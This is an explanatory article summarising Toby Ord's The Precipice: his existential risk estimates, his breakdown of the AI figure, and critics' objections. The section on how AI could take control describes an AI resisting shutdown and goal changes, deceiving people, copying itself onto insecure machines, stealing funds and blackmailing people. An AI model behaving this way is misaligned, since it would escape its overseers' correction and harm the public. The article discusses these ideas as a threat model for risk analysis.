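# Toby Ord's 2020 Talks at Google presentation of The Precipice

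## The talk, the book and the argument for taking existential risk seriously

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord spoke in Google's speaker series, Talks at Google, about his new book, *The Precipice*. The book is about existential risk, roughly the risk of a disaster that would destroy humanity's long-term future. Ord put the chance of such a disaster within the next hundred years at about one in six. The book came out in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March, as COVID-19 was spreading. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books counted some 250 pages of main text and another 200 or so of notes and technical appendices. There seems to be no public transcript of the Google talk, and its exact date and format are unclear. This account of Ord's argument therefore relies on the book and on his 2019 talk at EA Global London, a conference of the effective altruism movement,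 where he went through the book's case in order.

Ord is an Australian who came to Oxford for graduate work in philosophy and stayed. In 2009 he launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. He also helped start the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. When the book came out, he was a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. Wiblin (2026), introducing a July 2026 interview with him, describes him as a senior researcher at the university's AI Governance Initiative.

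In the book's introduction, Ord says he turned to existential risk "only reluctantly", after years of work on global health and poverty, because present suffering felt so much more concrete. He came to think that the risks to the future were just as urgent and more neglected, and that future people may have even less power to protect themselves than the poorest people now. At EA Global he said that the book's advances and royalties were going to organisations concerned with the long-term future, while the donations from his own income still went to global health. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Ord has advised, the UN Secretary-General's plan *Our Common Agenda* refers to the book extensively.

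### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, seems to have introduced the term in 2002, for outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* compares their definitions. Ord explained why he changed Bostrom's wording in an April 2020 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on such risks. If humans died out and another intelligent species happened to evolve on Earth later, it would also be intelligent life originating on Earth, and Ord did not want to count its success as ours.

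His "humanity" is broad enough to include what he calls our rightful heirs, which might be genetically altered descendants or even digital beings, so long as they could fulfil the potential that humans have now. He also doesn't mean that only humans matter. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes a passage where Ord adds that his focus on humanity is "not supposed to exclude" the value of other animals or the environment.

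Humanity can lose its potential in three ways. The most obvious is extinction. In the second, which Ord calls a world in ruins, a catastrophe damages the environment so badly that civilisation collapses everywhere and can never re-establish itself. In the third, a world in chains, a totalitarian regime takes control of the whole planet and keeps it indefinitely. The book more generally calls this last outcome unrecoverable dystopia, which Ord describes as a world with civilisation intact but "with little or no value". All three leave humanity with only a narrow range of bad futures and no way to recover.

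The requirement of permanence excludes even very large disasters. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, and perhaps one in ten worldwide, yet civilisation did not collapse, and Ord does not think it posed an existential risk. He told the Future of Life Institute that his guess was that humanity would survive even a full-scale nuclear war. A new dark age lasting a thousand years would not meet the definition either, provided people eventually recovered. The requirement also makes existential catastrophes hard to identify. Survivors of a collapse could not know whether humanity would ever recover, and calling a stable future a dystopia requires a judgement about what makes a future good.

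### How humanity came to the precipice

Ord begins his history with cooperation. A human alone in the wilderness is not exceptional, he writes. Humans became powerful because they could pool knowledge within a band and pass it down, so each generation added to what it inherited. Three transitions sped this up.

The Agricultural Revolution, about 10,000 years ago, cut the land needed to support a person by a factor of a hundred. Foraging communities had numbered hundreds of people at most, but by 2,000 years ago Han dynasty China had sixty million. Larger populations could support specialists, which led to writing, mathematics and law. The Scientific Revolution, about 400 years ago, gave people a systematic way to test explanations of nature and throw out the bad ones. About 200 years ago, the Industrial Revolution gave people access to the energy in coal and other fossil fuels, and income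 grew faster than population for a sustained period for the first time.

Ord thinks that, on balance, these changes did enormous good. Before the Industrial Revolution, 19 in 20 people lived on less than the equivalent of two dollars a day; by the time he wrote, one in ten did. Life expectancy had more than doubled, to 72 years. He admits there were harms, including the harder work and worse nutrition that followed the start of farming, and the damage that industry has done to the environment. But he says outright that he is not arguing against technology, which humanity will need to survive asteroids and other natural disasters.

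The same growth in power eventually gave humans the ability to destroy themselves. Ord dates this to the first atomic bomb, in 1945, when in his view the threat humanity posed to itself first exceeded the threat from nature. The date is partly symbolic, since a handful of early atomic bombs could not have ended the species. But within a few years of Hiroshima, a single thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War, and in the 1980s researchers described nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities darkens the sky for years and crops fail worldwide.

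His main evidence that the danger was real is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. American sailors were dropping warning charges around a Soviet submarine, B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost radio contact, crew members had passed out from the heat, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun. He ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and the political officer consented. On the group's other three submarines, those two officers could have fired without anyone else's consent. B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused and talked Savitsky into surfacing. The United States also twice came close to attacking Cuba, and its leaders did not know that Soviet forces there had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invasion fleet.

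Ord estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance that the crisis would have turned into nuclear war. He warns against reading this as the chance that humanity would have ended, because such a war might well leave survivors who could rebuild. The crisis is therefore good evidence that leaders can stumble towards a catastrophe nobody wants, but much weaker evidence about how often such a catastrophe would be existential.

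Newer technologies add to the danger. Ord is most concerned about biotechnology, which could produce engineered pandemics, and artificial intelligence, which he ranks as the largest single risk, at about one in ten over the century. He argues that humanity's wisdom, meanwhile, has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He uses "wisdom" to mean humanity's ability to make good decisions about its future, including the ability of rival countries to make them together. He takes the contrast between power and wisdom from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who was writing about nuclear winter.

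From this he concludes that the present period cannot last long. Either people will bring the risk down to a sustainable level or they will destroy themselves, and he expects one or the other to happen within a few centuries. He calls this period the Precipice, picturing humanity on a crumbling ledge beside a cliff, with safer ground ahead. The Precipice is a period of human history, unlike the Anthropocene, which is a proposed geological epoch of human influence on the environment.

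If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting four centuries and about a 16 percent chance of lasting ten. Ord expects the risk to grow without serious efforts at protection, which would make the odds worse. But the conclusion depends heavily on the size of the risk. A philosopher reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that someone more sceptical about estimating unprecedented events might put the risk at one in a thousand per century. Humanity would then have an even chance of lasting almost 70,000 years, and "one way or another, it ends soon" would no longer follow. The risk could also fall without anyone taking control of humanity's destiny, if the feared technologies turned out to be less dangerous than they look.

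Despite these views, Ord did not call for slower technological progress in 2020. He told the Future of Life Institute that if humanity were a single player, the problem would be fairly easy to solve by developing dangerous powers more carefully and investing in institutions. But with many countries, he said, if one held back, others would probably run ahead and create a similar amount of risk. He also thought that if the few people who cared about the long-term future argued against progress, they would waste their efforts and annoy the people they hoped to persuade. He said it would be better to work on wisdom.

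### Five reasons to care

Besides claiming that humanity is in danger, Ord gives five moral foundations for thinking that the danger deserves a great deal of the world's attention.

Ord first points to the people alive when a catastrophe struck, whom it would kill or whose lives it would ruin. Nobody needs an unusual moral theory to care about that. If the risk is anywhere near one in six, this reason alone would justify a large effort. It does less to explain why existential catastrophes are uniquely bad, because for the people alive at the time, a disaster that killed 99 percent of them would be nearly as bad as one that killed them all, even though humanity might recover from the first.

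That difference comes from the future, the foundation that Ord says inspires him most. Humanity is about 200,000 years old. A typical mammalian species lasts around a million years, the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions more, and if people could reach other stars, they might have trillions of years. Almost all of humanity's life would then lie ahead, and with it almost everything of value. That value can be measured in happy lives, but Ord says it could equally lie in beauty, discovery or fair societies.

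Another argument is based on what people owe to the past. Some ten thousand generations built up the knowledge and institutions that people now live by. The living can do nothing for those generations in return, but Ord suggests that they might owe it to them to do the same for their successors. The article *Ethics of existential risk* connects this idea with Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and "those who are to be born". The argument also has a conservative strand, because extinction would destroy every poem, temple and tradition that anyone has wanted to preserve.

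In his argument from virtue, Ord treats humanity as a group agent, in the way people speak of a nation's interests, and judges it impatient and imprudent. If a million-year lifespan were scaled to an eighty-year human life, humanity would now be sixteen, strong enough to get into serious trouble but not yet in the habit of thinking ahead. In the podcast interview he said that planning a couple of election cycles ahead, about eight years, would be like this teenager planning for the next eight hours, though on his scale it is between five and six hours. The last foundation is cosmic significance. Earth may hold the only intelligent life in the universe, and humans may be the only beings who can deliberately steer the future towards what is good or just.

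Because these reasons come from different moral traditions, Ord thinks the case is more robust than one based on a single theory, such as the view that people should maximise total happiness. Someone who rejects that view might still accept a debt to the past or the need for prudence. He says he included only reasons he finds compelling.

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews challenges this. It agrees that a decent range of views support reducing existential risk, but argues that the range leaves out some important ones. Many philosophers accept the procreation asymmetry, which holds that it is bad to create someone whose life will be not worth living, but not in itself good to create someone whose life will be happy. On this view, the many miserable lives in a long future count against it, but the many happy ones don't count in its favour. Some defenders of the asymmetry conclude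 that a peaceful extinction would be better than carrying on.

A different problem comes from the principle that causing harm is worse than allowing it. People who deflect an asteroid are in a way causally responsible for the lives that follow, including the wretched ones, whereas people who let it hit have only allowed the deaths. Familiar moral principles can therefore weaken the case for preventing extinction, or make it a close call. The reviewer does not say that the asteroid should be left alone, and few readers will conclude that it should.

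Ord has two replies. He suggests that even if the asymmetry is right, humans who survived might one day relieve the suffering of alien life. This is weak, since it relies on there being aliens in need of help and within reach. His better reply is that nobody can be certain the asymmetry is true, extinction is irreversible, and a humanity that survived could still choose a peaceful end later if it became convinced. The reviewer answers that survival can close off options too, because humanity might become trapped in a terrible future that it couldn't escape even through extinction.

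People who hold the asymmetry still have reason to fear a violent catastrophe, which would cut short billions of lives that are going well, and strong reason to fear a permanent dystopia. But the claim that extinction outranks nearly every other problem because of all the lives that would never happen depends on the value of adding future people, or at least of what they would achieve.

The argument also depends on the size of that value. The total risk may be large, but any one project will change it only slightly. The reviewer imagines choosing between saving 100 lives for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of preserving humanity's whole potential. If that potential is worth more than a billion times as much as the 100 lives, maximising expected value favours the gamble. Many people are reluctant to accept this, but the reviewer notes that avoiding the conclusion means giving up other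 principles that seem harmless.

### Security first, then reflection

Ord's plan, which he calls a grand strategy for humanity, has three phases. The first is to reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Humanity would need to deal with today's threats one by one and also create norms and institutions that keep the risk low as new threats appear.

With a constant existential risk of one in a million per century, Ord says, humanity would last about a million centuries on average. But any constant risk would eventually lead to catastrophe, so he would prefer one that keeps declining. If the risk began at one in a thousand per century and fell by one percent of its value each century, the risks over all future time would add up to about one in ten, leaving roughly a 90 percent chance that the catastrophe never happened. Ord sees no major obstacle in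 principle to humanity lasting millions of generations, but the difficulty is getting people to look that far ahead.

Once safe, humanity could begin what Ord calls the long reflection, a period for working out which future would be best. He thinks moral philosophy is not ready for this question, because it has mostly dealt with avoiding wrong actions and bad outcomes, and the study of what is positively good is much less developed. Scientists, engineers and political theorists would also have to contribute, since some attractive futures may be impossible. He would want careful thought before humanity decides whether to change *Homo sapiens*, for instance through genetic engineering.

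The final phase is to achieve humanity's potential. Ord is deliberately vague about what this would involve, but he offers some lower bounds. *The Long Reflection* (Ord, 2020), an extract from the book, describes ending the remaining persecution and intolerance among people and the injustices inflicted on billions of animals in the meat industry. Beyond that, Ord imagines settling the galaxy and finding kinds of experience that nobody can yet conceive of.

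Ord says that reflection can start now, but that reaching safety is the urgent task and "the rest can wait". The Notre Dame reviewer thinks this postpones too much philosophy, because people have to decide today which risks to work on, and that decision depends partly on ethics. There is wider agreement that a permanent dystopia would be terrible than that extinction would be, so someone unsure about the value of future people might put more effort into the risks that could lead to dystopia. The reviewer thinks AI carries a proportionately higher risk of dystopia than the other dangers do.

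## How Ord reached one in six overall and one in ten for AI

Ord's case for putting safety first depends on how large the risks are. In Table 6.1 of *The Precipice* he estimates the probability of each one over the hundred years from 2020. These estimates are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
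| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | **about 1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
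| Unaligned AI | about 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 50 |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **about 1 in 6** |
| **Total existential risk** | **about 1 in 6** |

The category "other anthropogenic risks" includes permanent dystopia, nanotechnology, radical scientific experiments and microbes that spacecraft might bring back from other planets.

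Ord says in the caption that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and that readers should rely on it only for the right order of magnitude. Some critics think even that is too precise. Aird (2020), a database of published existential risk estimates, quotes Ord's further warning that the numbers are not "completely objective". In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), Ord says he tried to keep these personal estimates apart from the scientific figures in the book, and didn't expect his account of a risk to compel anyone to accept his number for it. But he thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a whole book about "serious" risks without telling readers whether he meant one in a million or something much higher. In the book, he adds that he would "love to be pinned down", because other people can then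 see where he has gone wrong.

He also dates a catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which may come long before most of the deaths. So warming that passed a point of no return in 2100 and ended civilisation in 2300 would belong in the table.

### What 2,000 centuries of survival can show

Ord's evidence is strongest for natural risks. Humanity has survived for 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, the chance of surviving all of them is the chance of surviving one, raised to the power of 2,000. That chance is about 82 percent if the risk per century is 1 in 10,000, about 14 percent if it is 1 in 1,000, and about two in a billion if it is 1 in 100. Humanity's survival therefore rules out a natural risk of 1 in 100 per century and makes 1 in 1,000 look unlikely.

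This argument covers undiscovered hazards too. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and the theory that one killed the dinosaurs dates from 1980, but people had been surviving asteroids all along. If anything, the record should overstate today's natural risk, because humans spent most of their history on one continent and now live on many, with a much wider range of crops and technologies.

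Ord told the Future of Life Institute that natural risk should be below about 1 in 1,000 per century, but he told Wiblin and colleagues that it should be below 1 in 2,000. The choice depends on how lucky one is willing to believe humanity has been, since at 1 in 2,000 it would have had only a 37 percent chance of lasting this long. Either way, humanity's survival alone isn't enough to show that the risk is as low as the 1 in 10,000 in the table. But a typical mammalian species lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which implies an average extinction risk of around 1 in 10,000 per century.

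Direct study of particular hazards also helps, most of all with asteroids. Astronomers think they have found all four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across. In an average century, the chance that one of that size hits Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million. Ord puts the chance for the coming century at a hundredth of that or less, because the known ones are not on course to hit. His entry in the table is higher, but it also covers comets, which are harder to detect and deflect. Supervolcanoes account for nearly all of the natural total.

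Wiblin raised the problem of survivorship: if there had been thousands of planets with humans on them, and disasters had wiped out nearly all of them, the survivors would still see no such disaster in their own history and conclude that they were safe. Ord replied that survivors' histories can differ in length. If the risk were high, almost everyone asking whether they were safe would be asking early in their species' history, not 2,000 centuries in. The philosopher Arden Koehler, who co-hosted the interview, pointed out that a much younger species might not have had time to become clever enough to ask. Ord conceded that this complicates matters. He said that the book doesn't actively rely on any theory of such selection effects, but that some theories, if true, would be a problem for his claims.

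The method fails for new technologies because the record is too short. In 2020, nuclear weapons had existed for 75 years, and the ability to engineer pathogens for much less. Surviving those years is weak evidence that the risk is low, because even at a risk of one in six per century, humanity would survive a given century five times out of six. Ord says this doesn't make the anthropogenic risks high, only that he can't use history to lower his estimates of them, as he can with asteroids. He lists naturally arising pandemics with the anthropogenic risks for the same reason, since travel and trade have changed how diseases spread.

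Ord allows that the past offers some indirect comfort. People may have survived earlier shocks partly because they are resilient, which would help in a man-made disaster too. Mass murder is also rare given how easy it often looks, which suggests that few people want to commit it. But that record comes from a time when few people had the means to kill on a huge scale, and Ord says it will be a poor guide if a hundred times as many people get them.

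### Adding up the human-caused risks

Ord had hoped to show that climate change posed hardly any existential risk. He found a paper in *Nature* concluding that no amount of carbon dioxide could boil away the oceans and turn Earth into another Venus. He was less able to rule out a "moist greenhouse", with about 40°C of warming. Earth has been much hotter before, but sometimes with the continents arranged differently, and today's warming may be faster than any in the planet's history. He doesn't expect either outcome, and his estimate of 1 in 1,000 largely reflects doubts he couldn't resolve.

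Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones, mainly because people could intend to cause harm. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing every host doesn't help them spread. A military programme or a cult might aim to kill everyone. Ord thinks little of the risk comes from scientists who make viruses more dangerous to study them, because even an escaped strain would not be very different from the wild ones.

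Ord admits that his estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks is harder to defend. He reasons that people in 1920 or 1970 would have struggled to name the dangers that now look largest, so a fair share of this century's risk probably lies in things nobody has thought of. When Wiblin and Koehler asked about the figure, he said he was less able to explain why it shouldn't be higher.

To combine the entries, one multiplies the chances of surviving each of them. For AI that chance is 0.9. It is about 0.967 for engineered pandemics and the same for unforeseen risks, 0.98 for other anthropogenic risks, and about 0.997 for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together:

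0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.997 ≈ 0.82

That leaves a total risk of about 18 percent, close to Ord's rounded one in six (16.7 percent). The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the risks are independent, but this doesn't affect the answer much. Adding the entries instead gives 19 percent.

The total is much more sensitive to the entries, especially AI. Without AI, it would be about 9 percent. It would be about 6 percent if every entry were three times too high, and about 47 percent if every entry were three times too low. Ord presumably doesn't expect all his errors to be in the same direction, so this range is wider than his real uncertainty about the total, but it shows how rough the one in six estimate is.

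Ord must expect existential risk to fall a long way after this century. As Aird records, he also gives humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential. With a one in six risk this century, that requires at least a 60 percent chance of avoiding all later catastrophes if humanity survives this century. If the risk instead stayed at one in six every century, humanity would have a 16 percent chance of lasting ten centuries (five-sixths to the tenth power).

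### Taking the AI figure apart

Ord explained his one in ten estimate for AI by combining two probabilities. He told Wiblin and colleagues that there was about a 50 percent chance of people creating something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they did, he thought there was about an 80 percent chance that humanity would stay in charge of its future. That leaves a 20 percent chance of failure, and half of 20 percent is 10 percent.

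To estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks, Ord relied largely on a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50 percent chance that by 2061 AI would be "able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and a 10 percent chance that this would happen by 2025. Taken at face value, this would put the chance over a full century well above 50 percent. But as Ord reports in an endnote, some of the researchers got a slightly different question, about all occupations instead of all tasks, and their average date for a 50 percent chance was 2138, more than a century away. He reads the survey as a measure of what experts find plausible, not of when AGI will arrive. That seems about as much as it can show, since the change in wording moved the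 average date by 77 years. Ord also drew on his own knowledge of the field, and he was impressed by recent systems that could learn very different tasks, such as AlphaZero, which mastered both chess and Go from scratch with the same algorithm.

Ord had less evidence for the one in five chance of disaster given AGI. His main evidence was that the people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. People who choose that work were probably already more worried than average, though they have also thought about the problem for longer than most. In the 2016 survey, half of the researchers gave at least a 5 percent chance that the long-term effect of AGI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Replacing Ord's 20 percent with 5 percent would reduce the estimated risk from AI this century to 2.5 percent. Ord followed the wider field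 on whether AGI would arrive, but he was much more worried than the typical researcher about what would happen next.

Ord also defended starting from an overall impression of the risk and adjusting it as evidence comes in. Many people instead treat an unprecedented disaster as nearly impossible until someone proves otherwise, which he thinks may be a useful convention in science but isn't how a rational person forms beliefs. If experts give even odds of humans losing their place as the most intelligent beings around, he saw no reason to start out nearly certain that humans would stay in control. He suggested that a reasonable estimate of the chance of losing control might lie anywhere from 5 to 95 percent. He didn't consider a 2 percent estimate of AI risk far from his own, since modest evidence could move a person from one to the other and both would justify much the same actions.

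Ord's ranking of AI rests partly on how much about it is unknown, which is the reason given in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), and partly on two specific arguments. The first is an analogy with humanity's own rise to power, and the second is that a capable AI would have reasons to deceive people and take control. When Koehler asked whether his approach would make people worry most about whatever they knew least about, Ord replied that he would be much less concerned about AI without these two arguments.

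### How AI could take control

Ord sets out both arguments in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from the book published in Nautilus, and at more length in the chapter itself, which is reproduced in the forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*. He begins by saying that humans, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, can choose their future because of their mental abilities. He argues that if people built something that surpassed them in almost every domain, they should expect to lose control of their future unless they had a very good plan for keeping it.

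Ord argues that the obvious plan, giving the system human values, would not work with a leading approach of the time, which combined deep learning with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives reward for certain actions or results. Designers can write the reward rule by hand, for example by using the score in a video game, or the agent can infer it from watching people, as when an AI learns to fly a drone by observing an expert. Ord says human values are too complex to write down, and nobody yet knows how to infer them in full from behaviour. People also disagree with each other and change their minds. Any attempt in the near term would therefore produce a flawed copy. The flaws might do little harm in a weak system, but a powerful one could reshape the world according to them. Some developers would also want to win wars or make money, and might barely try to capture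 human values.

Ord expects a sufficiently intelligent AI system to resist being switched off if it was going wrong. A system that maximises reward will get less of it once it is off, so it has reason to stay on even without fear or an urge to survive. Staying on is useful for almost any other goal too. The system would resist changes to its reward function, because a system with new goals would do less to achieve the present ones. It would also have reason to acquire money and computing power, and to hide what it was doing until people could no longer stop it.

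Sceptics joke that such an AI would have to be clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to notice that nobody wanted this. Ord answers that it would notice, and that this would give it a reason to deceive people. Researchers don't know how to build a system that changes its own goals when it notices that they differ from what people want.

Ord thinks an AI could take over without robots. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power by using words to get other people to fight for them. In Ord's example, an AI gets onto the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers. It then takes over millions more machines, steals from the bank accounts on them, and pays or blackmails people to do physical work. Human criminals have already done each of these things. The AI would then be like a well-funded criminal underworld, but much harder to get rid of.

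From there the AI would still have to become more powerful than governments, a step Ord calls "more speculative" in the book. For instance, it might improve itself with stolen computing power, develop new weapons, or manipulate the leaders of major powers. Ord didn't claim that any system in 2020 could do this.

The result need not be extinction. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that even an AI that had gone badly wrong might not want to kill everyone, since humans could be the most interesting thing within its reach. It would still be an existential catastrophe if people permanently lost control of their future and the outcome was bad. He focused on a takeover because he found it the most plausible route, but he also mentioned deliberate misuse and people gradually handing over more power to AI. It isn't clear how much of the one in ten he meant these other two routes to account for.

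The argument explains how a takeover could happen, but the probability of one in five is Ord's judgement and doesn't follow from it. The argument also depends on what kind of AI people build. Ord said he would be a lot less worried about a system that only answered questions, if people couldn't or wouldn't turn it into an agent that pursues goals.

### Sceptics, alarmed researchers and the expected response

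Ord calls AI the most speculative of the major risks in the book, so he looked at what people in the field thought of it. Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher, had dismissed the worry as "very much a fringe argument". But Ord cites warnings of existential danger from Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Shane Legg, chief scientist at the AI company DeepMind. In the 2016 survey, 70 percent of the researchers agreed with Russell's broad argument for why advanced AI might be a risk. Some 48 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and 12 percent wanted it to have less. The worry is therefore not limited to outsiders, though, as Ord says, this doesn't show that the danger is real.

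Ord also thought that sceptics and people urging caution disagreed less than they seemed to. Sceptics mostly stressed that AGI was decades away and that regulating research immediately would be a mistake. He wrote that in 2020 the people urging caution generally agreed on the timescale and tended to ask for research, not regulation. The two groups still disagreed about whether a possible threat decades away should concern anyone yet. He suggested that this was partly because people used the word "conservative" differently. When the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi first discussed an atomic bomb, Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the bomb would work and take precautions. Ord saw the same split at a 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico, where some people used "conservative assumptions" to mean allowing for slow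 progress and others to mean allowing for an early danger.

Ord also considers the objection that researchers won't build AGI if they can see it would be disastrous, which gets stronger as more of them accept the risk. He thinks this restraint would hold if people were wise, altruistic and well coordinated. But estimates of the danger will vary, and the people with the lowest estimates will be the most willing to go ahead. Some might knowingly accept a 10 percent risk to everyone if they expected to reap most of the benefits themselves. Governments could restrain companies, but they would face the same temptation when competing with each other, and Ord expected an AI treaty to be even harder to verify than one on biological weapons.

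His estimates assume that people will do a fair amount about the danger. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if humanity carried on mostly ignoring these risks, he would put the total for the century at about one in three. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expected people to remove in time. He thought visible advances and some near misses would make the danger from AI and engineered pandemics hard to ignore. He wondered whether one in three should be the headline figure, because it is closer to the risk that a serious effort could eliminate. He kept to one in six because "business as usual" is hard to define, whereas a plain probability is his best guess about what will happen.

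## Questions from audiences and challenges from critics

There seems to be no public record of what the audience at Google asked Ord. He answered questions for EA Global in March 2020, and *Toby Ord* (Grimes, 2020) provides a lightly edited transcript.

### Questions at EA Global

The interviewer asked which one idea from the book Ord would pass on to people who already worked on the long-term future. He chose risk factors. People usually sort existential risks by cause, such as asteroids or pandemics. Global health researchers similarly sort ill health by disease, but they also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord wanted to ask the same kind of question about war between great powers. He guessed that eliminating such wars this century might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk.

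A tenth of one in six is about 1.7 percentage points, which is more than 150 times Ord's total for natural risks and over five times his combined estimate for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Since he put nuclear war itself at only 1 in 1,000, most of the benefit would have to come from making other risks less likely.

When asked which actions would obviously reduce existential risk, Ord suggested renewing New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that was due to expire the next year. He also wanted technology that could sequence the pathogens in patients with mysterious symptoms. People sometimes object that safety measures could backfire, for example because shelters against nuclear winter would reduce the harm a country risks by going to war. Ord thought that the added risk-taking normally cancels only part of the safety gained. He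 said the test should be whether a measure probably helps, since someone can find a sceptical argument against almost anything.

He also thought the effective altruism movement had neglected climate change. He had seen reports on the effects of six degrees of warming but none on substantially more, and he considered research on those extreme cases the most important way to help.

Ord didn't know whether faster economic growth would be good or bad for humanity's long-term prospects, though he expected its effect to be small compared with that of direct work on existential risk. He thought reducing existential risk was probably the best way to improve the long-term future, because many of the alternatives might only bring forward changes that would have happened anyway. If his life's work turned out to do harm, he thought the most likely reason would be that it had crowded out something better.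 Before writing the book, he had checked whether someone else should write it.

### Is a factor of three enough?

Michael Aird, who compiled the database of existential risk estimates, questioned several of Ord's numbers on the EA Forum in 2020. Ord had written that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and Aird was surprised that the margin was so small. He accepted that researchers have fairly good evidence and models for asteroids, but he thought someone could study many of the other risks for years and still be unsure of the order of magnitude. The possible errors are also lopsided, since the risk from AI could be a hundred times lower than Ord's estimate of one in ten but can't be a hundred times higher.

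The best reply came from a commenter who pointed out that Ord's numbers are credences. On this reading, the factor of three describes how far Ord thinks new information could easily move him. It is also roughly the margin within which an estimate has the right order of magnitude, because the halfway point between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 32, a factor of 3.2 from each.

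Aird said he had understood the margin this way and still found it narrow. He was especially surprised because Ord had written elsewhere about allowing for the chance that an argument is mistaken. In the book, Ord defines the probability of a catastrophe as "the credence humanity should have" given the best evidence, so his estimates aren't purely personal, and others can reasonably object that a number is too high or too confident.

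Aird seems to be right, at least for AI and the unforeseen risks, where little data exists to narrow the range. Ord's other remarks also suggest a wider margin. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a 2 percent estimate of AI risk was not far from his own, which is five times higher.

Some of Ord's estimates for individual risks also surprised Aird. Ord puts the risk from "other environmental damage", which includes running out of critical resources and losing biodiversity, at 1 in 1,000. That is the same as his estimate for nuclear war and ten times his estimate for naturally arising pandemics. Aird suspected it was too high but admitted he didn't really have an argument. He also said that just learning Ord's numbers had moved his own views a good deal towards them, because Ord had thought about the subject for much longer and nobody else had published such a comprehensive set. If many readers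 react this way, their agreement with Ord's numbers will be weak evidence that the numbers are right.

### What "unaligned AI" includes

Aird also couldn't tell what the one in ten for unaligned AI was an estimate of. He listed five kinds of AI catastrophe:

- An AI system doesn't try to do what its operators want, and perhaps seizes power.
- It tries to do what they want but makes a catastrophic mistake.
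- It obeys its operators, who are malicious or hungry for power.
- It follows the values that people think they have, but these differ from what they would value after reflection.
- It has no goals of its own but destabilises something else, such as nuclear deterrence.

Ord's book is mainly about the first of these, but Aird saw three ways to read the estimate. It might cover everything on the list, only some of the list with the rest negligible, or only some of the list with the rest serious risks that Ord never estimated. The second reading is a little hard to believe, because Ord's table includes a risk as small as one in a billion. If the third is right, his total for AI would be higher than one in ten. For example, if the missing routes added another 5 percent, the combined risk from all sources would rise from about 18 to about 22 percent.

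Ord's derivation of the one in ten figure partly clarifies what it covers, because it relies on the chance that humanity would fail to stay in charge of its future. Both a gradual handover to AI systems and a sudden takeover fit that description. It is less clear whether a dictator with an obedient AI would count, since a human would still be in charge but humanity as a whole would not. Some of that risk may belong under "other anthropogenic risks", which includes permanent dystopia. The one in ten therefore probably covers loss of control in general, and Ord seems to have left unclear where misuse belongs.

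### Lower estimates of AI risk

Ben Garfinkel, who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, which is 10 to 100 times lower than Ord's estimate for roughly the same period. Garfinkel said the AI estimate was the only one of Ord's that he meaningfully disagreed with, though he would probably lower the other man-made risks too. He argued that it seems very hard to kill virtually everyone, and that history suggests collapses are not permanent. Complex civilisations arose independently several times, and people recovered from the Bronze Age collapse and the fall of Rome within a couple of thousand years.

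This is a good argument against unrecoverable collapse, but it has less force against AI. Survivors of a fallen empire did not have to rebuild while something more capable than them tried to stop them. Garfinkel's low figure for AI came more from doubts about the classic arguments for an AI takeover. A questioner suggested that someone who accepted those arguments should put the risk at around 10 percent, and someone who didn't, but still expected AI to become very powerful, at around 1 percent. Garfinkel thought this sounded reasonable, but said the classic arguments might support a much higher number than 10 percent if they worked. He took Ord's estimate to be a weighted average of different views, and thought his own was more than high enough to justify a lot of work on the problem.

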